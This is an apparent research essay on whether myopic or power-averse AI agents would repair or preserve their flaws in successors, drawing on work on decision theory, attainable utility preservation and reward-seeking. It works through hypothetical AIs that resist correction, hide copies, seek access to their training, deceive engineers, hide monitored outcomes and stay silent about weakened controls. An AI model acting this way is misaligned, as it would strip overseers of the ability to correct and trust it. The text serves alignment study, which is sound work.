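Sometimes the AI's current task is to design its successor. The AI will then produce whichever design the engineers score highest, because its reward depends on that score. If they can recognise a myopic design, they will probably get one. But the AI tries to meet their standard only because they are scoring the design at that moment, and a design that merely looked myopic would earn the same score.

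An episodically myopic agent cares what its successor does only until the episode ends. Suppose an episode consists of ten tasks and the AI can replace itself after the fourth. It wants a successor that will do tasks 5 to 10 well. A successor that also cared about task 11 might neglect task 10 to prepare for it, so the AI has a reason to give its successor the same deadline. It has no such reason if the successor takes over after task 10, as happens when developers retrain the AI between episodes, because it doesn't care about later tasks.

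This agent also protects a wrong deadline. If the designers wanted the AI to care about ten tasks but it learned to care about twelve, at task 8 it will see a correction as a plan to neglect tasks 11 and 12.

### Exponential discounting

The software AI with a discount factor of 0.1 prefers a successor with the same discount factor. Suppose its successor can build two tools at step 2. Building each tool loses 1 in work at step 2. The better tool then gains 20 at step 3, and the worse one gains 5. From step 1, the AI values the better tool at (0.1 × −1) + (0.01 × 20) = 0.1 and the worse one at (0.1 × −1) + (0.01 × 5) = −0.05, so it wants its successor to build only the better tool.

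The AI wants its successor to build one tool but not the other, and a successor with a discount factor of 0.1 will do that. The perfectly myopic successor that the designers want would build neither tool, and a successor with a discount factor of 0.9 would build both. The AI would therefore give up as much as 0.1 in value to avoid the designers' correction and as much as 0.05 to avoid a more patient successor, so it preserves its discount factor whether or not that factor is the right one.

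This preference is weak because the AI cares so little about later tasks. If its discount factor is 0.1 and no task can be worth more than 1, all the later tasks together are worth at most 1/9 to it, so it will accept any change in exchange for a gain of more than 1/9 on the current task. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the same future at up to 9 and could have reason to make much larger sacrifices to stay patient. An accident that raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9 might therefore be much harder to reverse than to cause.

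Exponential discounting is also a special case. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that if an AI's goals emerge unpredictably from its code, they will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are. This treats the AI's goals too much like a random draw, because exponential discounting is the most common kind in machine learning and a system trained with it might acquire something similar. But a trained AI may not discount the way its training did, and one that learns from human behaviour could pick up human inconsistencies.

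### A moving window

An agent with a moving window counts the next few rewards in full and ignores all later ones. The window moves forward with time, so the agent continually starts to value rewards it previously ignored.

Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks two steps ahead and can collect a payment once. The payment is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. At step 1 the agent decides to wait for 2/3. At step 2 it can see the 3/4 and decides to wait again. It always plans to collect at the next step and never does, so it ends up with nothing. An exponential discounter would choose a step at which to collect and keep to it. They add that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead without serious trouble, presumably because few games reward players in this way.

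If the agent could foresee its change of mind, it would want to prevent it. Suppose an agent with a two-step window will have to choose between two plans at step 2. One plan yields 5 at step 2 and 0 at step 3. The other yields 3 and then 4. The step-2 agent sees both steps and takes the second plan, because 7 is more than 5. The step-1 agent sees only as far as step 2, so it prefers the first plan, which yields 5 rather than 3. It would sacrifice up to 2 units of reward to make its successor ignore step 3.

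Suppose the designers wanted absolute myopia but built an agent with a two-step window by mistake. At step 1, the agent has a reason to build a successor that cares only about step 2, which is what the designers wanted. The agent may appear to repair itself, but only because its window is two steps wide. An agent with a ten-step window would want its successor to count nine rewards at step 2, eight at step 3, and so on until step 10.

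The step-1 agent therefore tends to favour a successor whose preferences end at a fixed deadline. After that deadline, the successor would have no motive to do its engineers' tasks or to remain short-sighted. The designers wanted an AI that cares about each task as it comes, but the step-1 agent has no reason to preserve that feature because it never cared what would happen after the deadline.

### Present bias and hyperbolic discounting

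A present-biased agent gives more weight to the current reward than to any later one. Suppose it values every later reward at half its size, and at step 2 it must choose between 6 immediately and 10 one step later. The step-2 agent values the 10 at 5, so it takes the 6. At step 1, both rewards are in the future, so the agent values them at 3 and 5. It therefore wants its successor to wait, and would give up as much as 2 units of current reward to ensure this.

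The step-1 agent favors its immediate reward but gives the same weight to every later reward. It therefore wants its successor, and every agent after that, not to discount at all.

Hyperbolic discounting has a similar effect. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Tuesday it can choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it prefers to wait, but on Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. People make similar reversals. Lattimore and Hutter cite research in which many people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but chose $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

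According to Miller and Yampolskiy, a rational agent can't regard this disagreement as harmless. The agent's utility function already specifies how it wants to divide resources between later periods. If the agent were content for its successor to divide them differently, it would have a different utility function. They suggest the agent could solve the problem by changing the weight on a reward t periods in the future from 1/(1 + t) to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the change. The successor then keeps using the weights the original agent gave to each date.

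This change makes the successor grow more patient over time. At the moment of the change, when m = 0, the next period counts for half as much as the present one. When m = 9 it counts for 10/11 as much, and when m = 99 it counts for 100/101 as much. The original agent already valued days 100 and 101 almost equally, and its successor still does when day 100 arrives.

But an agent can show the same reversals without any bias towards the present. Some economists have modelled people who care equally about all times but can only guess at distant outcomes. These people sensibly trust forecasts less the more distant the outcome, so they act as if they discounted the future hyperbolically. Such a person doesn't want to bind her later self, who will differ only in knowing more. An AI that seemed myopic for this reason would stop seeming so as its forecasts improved, even if its preferences never changed.

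### How an almost myopic agent can build a long-term one

The pull towards patience can be strong even when the agent cares very little about any one later step. Suppose the designers wanted absolute myopia but got an agent that gives the current reward a weight of 1 and each of the next 1,000 rewards a weight of 0.05. This agent seems almost perfectly myopic, because it will give up 1 unit of reward now only for at least 20 units at a single later step.

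Now suppose the agent can build a fully patient successor. By investing early in tools and knowledge, this successor would gain 1 more than an almost myopic one at each of the 1,000 later steps. That gain is worth 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 to the agent today. If its current task is worth 10, it will abandon the task to build the successor.

The successor counts all the remaining rewards in full, so it would lose 1 per step, or nearly 1,000 in total, by going back to the old weights. It would give up that much to stay patient, almost twenty times the maximum of 50 that the original agent would have given up to become patient. It would therefore have a strong motive to stop engineers who noticed the change and tried to reverse it.

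An agent that discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.05 also gives the next reward a weight of 0.05, but its weights then shrink so fast that a gain of 1 at every future step is worth only about 0.053 to it, compared with 50 to the other agent. An engineer who tested only how each agent trades the current task against the next one would miss this difference. She would find it if she tested the task after that, which has a weight of 0.0025 for the exponential agent and still 0.05 for the other. Harms conceded that how close an AI is to corrigibility depends on how one measures the distance, and the same is true of myopia.

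The figure of 50 assumes that the agent is sure it can build the successor. If its chance of success were 1%, the attempt would be worth only 0.5, and the agent would stick to a task worth 10. An almost myopic agent may therefore behave well only until it becomes good at designing other agents.

### Whether the agent would act on its preference

An agent can't do anything about a change in its preferences unless it knows the change is coming. Economists call a person naive if he doesn't foresee such a change. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who plans to play video games today and clean his room tomorrow, and makes the same plan every day. A sophisticated person foresees the change and might promise his roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow.

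A sophisticated agent that can't bind its successor has to plan around what the successor will choose. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a safe option worth 8 or move on to a second choice, between outcomes it now values at 9 and 5. It knows that its discount weights will have changed by then and that it will pick the outcome it now values at 5, so it takes the 8. If it could bind its successor to the outcome worth 9, it would gain 1.

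*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) calls the general approach "consistent planning", in which the agent looks for a strategy that none of its later selves would want to abandon. There may be more than one such strategy. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with the growing payment has two, since it could collect at the first odd-numbered step or at the first even-numbered one. The step-1 agent should wait for the 2/3 if the step-2 agent is going to collect, but otherwise it should take the 1/2 now because it will see no payment within its window. The agents at different steps might also try to bargain, depending on how they reason about each other's choices.

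An AI may not need to edit its goals to control what its successor does. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could leave the successor with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information, so that the successor finds it safer to follow the old plan than to make its own. The software AI could delete a tool or lock a schedule. Engineers who monitored only its goals would miss such changes.

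Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an AI might leave its inconsistency alone. Its creators may have blocked such changes, or the change may take too many resources at a critical moment. An AI might also wait until people no longer control it, because an earlier change would alert them. This matters little for a perfectly myopic agent, which has no reason to wait, but an agent with small weights on 1,000 later steps could have one.

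### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

These examples assume that an agent judges a successor by how well it would serve the agent's present goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals for this reason. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality. They argue that dropping a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

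In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives the goal up, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. They conclude that she was not means-irrational on either day, because there was no cake to eat on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* answered by adapting another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic thought that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that there won't be one unless she keeps the goal. Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They hold that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up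 to fail at a goal that it will no longer have when the failure occurs. The critic replied that neglecting a necessary means makes someone means-irrational, whether or not she still has the goal when the failure occurs.

The critic seems to be right about any agent that chooses actions by their expected effect on what it now values. If Marian's present standard gives weight to the state of the wall tomorrow, then by that standard not pressing the button is worse than pressing it. Southan accepted in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He said he was arguing only that dropping a goal isn't instrumentally irrational, not predicting what an agent will do. So an AI could still build the successors described above. And if agents can drop their goals without being irrational, they can drop their myopia too.

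Other participants thought the argument fits only myopic agents. One of them added that the myopia would have to be extreme, because an agent that plans just two steps ahead has a reason to keep its goal. If it changed the goal at the first step, it might do the wrong thing at the second. Southan replied that his argument doesn't depend on whether the agent is myopic, and that the real disagreement is about what it means to have a goal.

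The two-step reply is correct if planning ahead means giving weight to the second step. An absolutely myopic agent could predict the next thousand steps perfectly and still not care about them. An agent that cares about two steps also has reason to preserve only the parts of its goal that affect the second step. The participant who made the reply imagined an AI that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone and is still gathering materials. This AI could drop the ban on killing without doing worse by its goal over the two steps, provided that killing would not help it make more paperclips at the next step.

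The agent with a two-step window wants its successor to value the same things at step 2 but to ignore step 3. A little foresight therefore gives an agent some reason to preserve what it cares about, but no general reason to preserve how far ahead it looks.

### Valuing myopia for its own sake

The almost myopic agent built a patient successor because it cared only about rewards and had no preference for being myopic. Designers could try to add that preference. Harms's AI that wanted to want only paperclips could correct itself because its goal was about its own desires, and a desire to be myopic might seem to work the same way.

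Suppose the agent also assigns a value of 60 to having a myopic successor. If it counts the 60 in full, it builds the myopic successor, because it would gain only 50 from a patient one. But whether the successor is myopic is a fact about step 2 and after. If the agent gives that fact a weight of 0.05, as it does everything else in the future, the 60 is worth 3 today and the agent builds the patient successor. If the agent is absolutely myopic, the 60 is worth nothing. The preference can lead the agent to build a myopic successor only if the agent exempts it from its own myopia, and the agent then cares about the future in at least one respect.

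An AI that wanted all its later versions to be myopic would have a reason to find out what its engineers were planning for next year, even if this were its only long-term concern. If they planned to make the next version more patient, it might hide copies of itself or seek access to the training system to undo their work. Designers wanted myopia partly to prevent this kind of long-term scheming.

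A more modest preference would extend only to the next successor. Each agent would want the next one to be myopic and to have the same preference about the one after it, so myopia could be passed on without any agent looking far ahead. This seems much safer, but it is still a concern about the future, and myopia would stop being passed on as soon as one agent misjudged its successor or an accident of training removed the preference.

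Designers could also attach the value to the agent's present act. Miller and Yampolskiy mention that an AI might directly dislike modifying its utility function. If building a patient successor carried a penalty of 60 at the current step, even the almost myopic agent would refuse, without needing to value anything that happens later. Of the versions considered here, this one fits best with myopia, although the agent must still base its present choice on a prediction about its successor. But the penalty gives it no reason to remove a flaw it already has, or to object when somebody else makes the successor patient. If the penalty applied to every modification, the agent would also refuse to help its engineers correct it.

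Any of these agents could also be wrong about what myopia is. If the software AI thinks that a discount factor of 0.1 counts as myopic, it will give its successor a discount factor of 0.1. The discount factor would move towards 0 only if the AI wanted its successor to be myopic in the sense its engineers intended, and accepted that they might know better than it does what that sense is. Its motive to repair itself would then come from its deference to the engineers rather than from its myopia.

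## How reasoning about itself can lead an agent out of myopia

An agent with an entirely short-term goal can still act as if it cared about the future. This can happen when it considers who else reasons as it does, what point in time it has reached, or why it exists. Checking only its discount factor would not reveal the problem.

### The button

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger imagine an agent with a button. Pressing the button gives the agent a reward of 1 in the current episode but takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptive AI does in training, so the designers want an agent that presses the button.

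Each agent cares only about the reward in its own episode, which depends on what it does and on what its predecessor did:

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | −9 | 1 |
| Agent refrains | −10 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both columns. Causal decision theory rates an act by what the act will cause. An agent that uses it presses, because nothing the agent does now can change its predecessor's choice.

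But the predecessor was probably the same AI with the same goal. If the agent assumes that they both reason alike, it can rule out the cases in which they choose differently. The agent then gets −9 if both press and 0 if both refrain, so it expects to gain 9 by not pressing. This reasoning is called superrationality. The agent refrains for its own gain, and its successor's 10 points are a side effect.

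The two agents don't have to be exactly alike. If the agent assigns probability q to its predecessor having made the same choice, pressing is worth 1 − 10q and refraining is worth −10(1 − q), so refraining is better whenever q is above 0.55. The first agent in the series has no predecessor and loses 1 by refraining, but it may not know that it is the first. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that a predecessor exists and reasons exactly as it does, it will refrain too.

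The argument is weaker if the agent can see what its predecessor did. An agent that sees its predecessor refrained already has the benefit and would gain 1 by pressing. It would still refrain only if it followed the policy it would have chosen before looking, as agents that use updateless decision theory do.

It is less clear what the 10 points stand for in a real case of deception. Xu and Hubinger suggest they could stand for the AI's existence, because training might have changed the AI beyond recognition if it had revealed its faults. An AI could reason that it exists only because earlier versions hid their faults, and that it should hide its own for the same reason. Xu and Hubinger also suggest the points could stand for deployment, which may be unlikely for any one version of the AI but would be very valuable to it.

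A myopic agent can also make an ordinary deal that binds its later self. Suppose another system offers the software AI extra computing time today if it can guarantee that it will give time back tomorrow. The AI doesn't care about tomorrow, but it will schedule the transfer so that its later self can't cancel it, because otherwise it won't get the extra time today.

### Not knowing when or whether one exists

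In another version of the example, pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press. But if it doesn't know which step it is at, and thinks it has probability p of being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so it will refrain if p is more than 10%. To an observer who knows that this is step 5, the agent seems to be protecting agents a thousand steps away, when it is only protecting itself. Philosophers call doubt about one's own place in the world anthropic uncertainty.

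Xu and Hubinger compare this with two selfish players, Alice and Bob, who each choose whether to cooperate. They get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a referee swaps their moves. When only one of them cooperates, each then gets 0.5 on average. Alice now does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, since she gets 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates and 0.5 instead of −1 if he doesn't. Similarly, an AI that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment may behave deceptively because the possible gain outweighs the loss.

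In the example for doubts about existence, the agent chooses between two buttons. STOP ends the series and gives the current agent 1. DEFERENCE costs the current agent 1 and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that is sure it exists should press STOP. But the agent might be part of a simulation that its earlier self is running to decide whether to let it exist. The earlier self wants the 10 points, so it has a reason to allow only a successor that will press DEFERENCE.

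This resembles a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a coin and asks you for money. He explains that if the coin had landed the other way, he would have paid you a large sum, provided he had predicted that you would pay him now. Xu and Hubinger point out that the earlier self may not need to simulate its successor, because it might be able to work out what the successor would do. A deployed AI could then defer to the values of earlier versions in case its existence depends on doing so. With the rewards in the example, this makes sense only if the agent values existing more than the 1 unit of reward it gives up by deferring. An agent that cares only about the current reward might not value existing that much.

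A myopic AI can also act on long-term aims by imitating somebody who has them. A language model whose only goal is to produce convincing text will write plans that look decades ahead if it is asked how a famous founder would run a company. If it infers that the text is about an AI trying to escape from its developers, it may write that AI's plans instead. If the model is connected to tools that carry out what it writes, the plans can have much the same effect as if the character's aims were its own.

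### A deliberately limited decision theory

Most of these problems arise because the agent is too clever about its own situation. Xu and Hubinger therefore propose looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would meet five conditions:

1. It never cooperates with copies of itself merely because they are copies, and it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind a second box containing $1,000.
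2. It tries to cheat on acausal trades, which are deals between parties who never communicate and cooperate only because each predicts what the other will do. It can't commit itself in advance.
3. It never reasons about anthropic uncertainty, and always thinks it knows who it is.
4. It never gives in to counterfactual muggings.
5. It never turns itself into an agent without these limits, and never builds one.

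The fifth condition protects the other four, since an agent that met only those could build a successor that met none of them.

The third condition may be too weak as stated. One commenter pointed out that an agent can be certain both of who it is and that it is in a simulation. Designers would have to give it a much more specific belief, roughly that people made it and that no other intelligence arranged those people's world. The commenter doubted that anyone could shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and expected such an agent to be about as hard to build as an aligned one.

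### Whether a causal agent would keep its limits

According to Xu and Hubinger, causal decision theory meets the first, second and fourth conditions and possibly the third, but violates the fifth. Causal agents would modify themselves because they do worse on many problems than agents that accept such deals. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* likewise predicts that any sufficiently powerful AI built to use the theory would soon abandon it.

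Suppose a causal agent knows that its successor will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and that the predictor will first read the successor's code. Because the code it writes today will cause the prediction, the agent writes a successor that takes only the closed box, which will get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this successor as taking only the closed box if the predictor studied the successor's code, but both boxes if the predictor studied its maker and worked out what the maker would build. It takes both in the second case because that prediction doesn't depend on anything that happened after the successor was created. Any agents the successor builds will also treat the moment of the successor's creation as the dividing line.

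The modification gains the agent $999,000, but not until tomorrow. An agent that gives tomorrow a weight of 0.1 values that gain at $99,900 today, while an absolutely myopic agent values it at nothing. The claim that causal agents modify themselves therefore assumes that they care about the future.

Even some concern for the future may not be enough to lead an agent out of myopia. In the original button example, a causal agent with a discount factor of 0.05 values pressing at 1 − (0.05 × 10) = 0.5. It values its successor's pressing at a twentieth of that, which is still positive, so it prefers a successor that presses to a superrational one that might refrain.

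An absolutely myopic agent will still modify itself if it benefits immediately. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* compares several cases. In one, an AI is rewarded for choosing the same action as a person, and can first choose its decision algorithm. A causal agent gains nothing by changing its algorithm, because it would already have picked the action most likely to match. In another, the AI imitates an imaginary person who can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. The AI relies on an internal model of this group, and if it can alter that model while modifying itself, it will make the model give the same answer every time, because a constant answer is easier to match. The change earns a reward on the present task, so the AI doesn't need to care about the future to make it.

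The same post proposes a modified theory called lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT. Before deciding, an LCDT agent removes from its model of the world any effect its decision has on other agents' decisions or on its own later ones. It assumes that those decisions will follow fixed probabilities whatever it does. Since it sees no effect from modifying itself, it is indifferent to doing so, and according to the post it should do whatever takes the least effort, which is nothing. But an indifferent agent would also not object to a change that came with a small immediate reward.

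LCDT has other drawbacks. An agent that uses it can't ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe asking affects what she will do. One commenter noted that the agent becomes indifferent to all its rewards if a person hands them out. The agent also has to recognise which parts of the world are agents. If it models a person as a machine in which no single part counts as an agent, it can plan to deceive her. It can also still start a long project, such as building a factory, if it already expects its later self to continue the work.

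Abram Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies a property he calls tiling, which is related to the fifth condition. Tiling concerns which features of an agent persist when the agent can modify itself. His basic results are about versions of updateless decision theory. Agents that follow this theory accept the kinds of deals that a limited agent is supposed to refuse.

### Training an agent to refuse such deals

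Ordinary training might produce most of the limits without any special decision theory. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argued that a common form of reinforcement learning teaches reward-seeking agents not to cooperate in such cases. This kind of training strengthens an action according to the reward that follows it. In the button example, an agent that presses gets 1 more than one that refrains, whatever its predecessor did. Training therefore strengthens pressing, even though nearly every agent then ends up with −9.

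This depends on how developers select agents. If they run several versions of an AI for many episodes and keep the one with the highest total reward, a version that always refrains from pressing will beat one that always presses. Training also shapes behavior only in the situations that come up during training. The commenter was more worried about an AI that thinks it is in a simulation, because it might seek the same rewards in training as any other AI, which would leave training with nothing to select against.

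Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives another reason why the protection may be fragile. It considers an AI that chooses each action only for that action's own reward. Suppose some of these actions could seize control of the reward system with help from earlier ones. In theory, training produces causal agents that wouldn't return the favour afterwards, so the AI would have no reason to help when choosing the earlier actions. But once it controlled the rewards, returning the favour would mean giving up almost nothing. Even slight concern for its other actions' rewards, or a habit of honouring deals that require little of it, could be enough to make it cooperate.

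Training also stops changing a system after deployment unless the developers continue to train it. If the software AI first works out the argument for leaving the button alone a month after deployment, it may lose a point in that episode, but without further training, the reasoning that led it to refrain won't change.

### Rewards from the distant future

These possibilities became more pressing in 2026, as researchers studied whether current models seek reward for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure this tendency, since a model can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. A reward-seeking model that cares only about the reward for the current episode might not be safely short-sighted, because somebody could assign that reward years later.

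Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that whoever eventually holds power, whether a person or an AI, will probably reward past AIs that helped, because doing so would take so few resources. A model that expects this may start to serve whoever it thinks will win, even if it never receives a message from them. The piece calls this plausible but quite uncertain.

Suppose the software AI reviews a change that would weaken the company's control over its systems. It would get a reward of 1 for reporting the change. It also thinks there is a 5% chance that whoever benefits from the change will later give this episode a reward of 100 because the AI kept quiet. The expected value of keeping quiet is 5, so it doesn't report the change.

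This AI cares only about reward for the current episode, even if that reward comes much later. An AI that cared only about what happens today would ignore a reward in ten years. However, it might think there is a 5% chance that it is already in a simulation run by that future power, which will give it the 100 immediately. Keeping quiet would then again have an expected value of 5. Redwood Research also mentions this possibility and calls it speculative.

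Developers can try to make the future reward less likely. Redwood Research suggests deleting the records of an AI's monitoring work so that nobody can reward that exact episode later, although this wouldn't rule out rewards in simulations. Developers could also offer rewards themselves, since the same reasoning gives the AI a motive to help them if it expects them to stay in control and keep their promises. Redwood Research also recommends training models to respond only to incentives that come from developers. These remedies depend on the AI's beliefs about who will hold power, and developers may find those beliefs hard to control.

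### Whether long-term values win out

An AI may also stop being myopic because it thinks for a long time about what it wants. Redwood Research considers an AI with mostly short-term goals and a little concern for the long term. It thinks the long-term goals are somewhat likely to become dominant as the AI reflects, because a goal such as getting a high reward now gives the AI little reason to preserve that goal. For the same reason, the commenter who thought training would produce most of the limited decision theory made an exception for the fifth condition.

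Short-term goals may also stop making sense. A model that has always pursued reward might find strong evidence that nobody is training it any more, so there is no reward to pursue. It could keep acting as if it were in training, fall back on other motives, or begin to ask what it should want. Redwood Research thinks the results of such reflection are hard to predict.

A company may run thousands of copies of the same AI. If even one copy adopts an ambitious goal, it has a reason to spread that goal to the others through shared memory files, messages or code. As an example of an accidental trait that spread in a similar way, Redwood Research cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

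The argument is uncertain. Redwood Research concedes that an AI's future motives can also matter to its shorter-term goals, and that an AI may have a principled objection to becoming misaligned. Long reflection also takes resources away from an AI's task. But if the AI can already get everything it wants in the short term, even a slight concern for the long term may decide what it does with its remaining time.

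### What perfect myopia protects against

An absolutely myopic agent doesn't care about a successor's winnings in Newcomb's problem or a reward that arrives in ten years, and it has no long-term values that reflection could strengthen. Such reasoning can lead an agent out of myopia only if its myopia is already imperfect, though a very small imperfection may be enough.

Perfect myopia gives no such protection against anthropic uncertainty, because an agent that doesn't know where it is in time, even a causal one, may think the distant penalty will fall on itself. Causal decision theory would stop an agent from refraining on superrational grounds, but a perfectly myopic agent has no reason to ensure that its successor uses that theory. Myopia also doesn't prevent an agent from imitating a long-term planner if imitation is its current task.

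When the agent leaves the button alone, it is trying to get the highest reward it can in this episode, so it hasn't lapsed by its own standard. An engineer might change its mind by showing it that it was at step 5, but not by merely telling it that she had wanted an agent that presses the button.

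## Whether a power-averse agent would make itself more power-averse

Unlike a perfectly myopic agent, a power-averse agent may care what its successor is like. If it dislikes gaining power at any time, a flaw that will give it power next year makes its current plans worse by its own standards. Whether this leads it to correct itself depends on exactly what it is averse to.

Suppose the engineers want the software AI to hold no more access to the company's systems than its current task needs. Its reluctance could take four forms:

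1. A penalty on its own power. The AI values finished work and subtracts something for each unit of power it gains.
2. A rule against certain acts. The AI won't keep a password or claim extra servers, whatever it would gain by doing so.
3. A dislike of anyone holding great power. The AI would mind if the company or a rival AI gained control of the network, just as it would mind gaining control itself.
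4. An aversion held only because the overseer wants it. The AI has no objection of its own to power, and avoids it because the engineers want it to.

The table applies four of the conditions for self-repair to each form.

| Form | Standard points outside the agent | Treats its own version as fallible | Cares what its successor is like | Faults it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on own power | No | No | Only if it counts the successor's power as its own | Lapses |
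| Rule against acts | No | No | Only if the rule covers later acts or the building of successors | Lapses |
| Dislike of anyone's power | No | No | Yes | Lapses |
| Overseer's wish | Yes | Yes, if it knows it may have misread her | Yes, as far as she does | Lapses, and wrong standards if it asks her |

The remaining condition is that someone can act on the agent's report. This depends mostly on how well the engineers understand what caused the fault, so it is about the same for each form. But a repair can require power, which matters to an agent that avoids power.

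### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give a formula for a penalty of the first kind. They worry that designers will give an agent the wrong reward. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment before anyone notices the mistake, correcting the reward won't mend the equipment. They therefore want the agent to preserve its ability to pursue many other goals, since this will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

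The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main reward R. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how much of auxiliary goal i the agent could achieve from situation s if it took action a and then did its best to pursue that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

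SCALE(s) can be the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the result doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary goals. λ sets how much the penalty matters. According to Turner and his co-authors, it loosely expresses how wrong the designers think R might be.

An administrator's password would help with almost any goal, so taking one raises most of the Qᵢ and brings a large penalty. The formula also penalises losses of ability, such as those caused by breaking the equipment. An older method, relative reachability, penalises only losses. Under that method, an agent that expects its engineers to switch it off could hide from them without penalty, because it can do more in hiding than it could when switched off.

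Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. They chose the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. The full version of the agent passed every test, including one in which it had to leave its off-switch alone even though this meant never reaching its goal. Turner also included the method in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

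These results are about how an agent behaves under a given penalty, and they don't show which penalty it would choose for its successor.

### What a penalty leads the agent to repair

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the software AI subtracts 6 for each unit of power it gains, now or later. It discovers that it has a habit, left over from training, of requesting administrator access whenever a job fails. This habit has a 0.2 chance of leading it to take 5 units of power it has no use for, so the expected penalty is 0.2 × 5 × 6 = 6. If removing the habit reduces the value of its work by 1, the AI gains 5 overall by removing it.

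This is the best case for self-repair, and absolute myopia has no equivalent. The power-averse AI has a reason to look for its own lapses and remove them before they do harm. If it counts a successor's power as its own, it also has a reason not to pass them on to its successor.

Sometimes the repair would take more power than it saves. If the AI needed 1.5 units of control over its own training to remove the habit, it would incur a penalty of 9 to avoid one of 6. It would do better to tell the engineers about the habit and let them remove it. This counts in favour of power aversion, because the penalty gives the AI a reason to leave the repair to people.

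The AI's aversion can also seem to grow when it doesn't. Suppose the AI applies a penalty of 6 to each unit of power it gains, and is designing a successor that will notice only 60 per cent of the power it gains. With the same penalty, the successor would act as though the penalty were 3.6. The AI would give it a penalty of 10 instead, because 0.6 × 10 = 6. An engineer who compared the two penalties might conclude that the successor was more power-averse, but it would make the same choices as the AI.

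### A penalty that is too small

Now suppose the engineers meant the penalty to be 10, but training produced 6. The AI can fix one program (plan A) or rewrite the whole system, which requires twice as much power (plan B).

| | Task value | Power gained | Score at a penalty of 6 | Score at a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Plan B | 14 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The AI prefers plan B. A successor with a penalty of 10 would choose plan A whenever such a choice arose, and the AI scores plan A at 7, which is 1 lower than plan B. The AI therefore has a reason to give its successor a penalty of 6 and to refuse the engineers' offer to change its own penalty. Explaining that they meant 10 wouldn't remove that reason, because the AI isn't trying to have the penalty they meant.

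*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) finds a similar incentive in a mathematical model. The agent tends to preserve its reward function, although it may switch to an equivalent one. The software AI, for instance, wouldn't object if the engineers doubled the value of every task and raised the penalty to 12, because its choices would stay the same. It would object only if they changed how much it values power relative to work.

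However, the AI's aversion to power limits how far it would go to resist the correction. Locking the engineers out of the training system would itself increase the AI's power. If the AI expects to face only one choice like the one between A and B, blocking the correction gains it 1, so it would accept at most a sixth of a unit of extra power. If it expects 60 such choices, it would accept up to 10 units. It might also find a way to resist that its penalty doesn't cover, such as telling the engineers that the penalty is already 10.

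By contrast, an AI that avoids power only because its engineers want it to would treat the figure of 10 as information about what it should aim for. Similarly, an AI that deferred to its engineers about the meaning of myopia would accept their correction.

Turner and colleagues describe a repeated process in which the designers supply a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers revise it. They don't expect the agent to correct its own reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) automates part of the process by using conformal methods to adjust λ while the system is running. These statistical techniques can keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes within a guaranteed limit. The penalty can then improve even if the agent doesn't want to improve it. But an agent that foresaw λ rising from 6 to 10 would have a reason to prevent the rise, perhaps by hiding the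 outcomes the adjustment depends on.

### Power that the agent doesn't count

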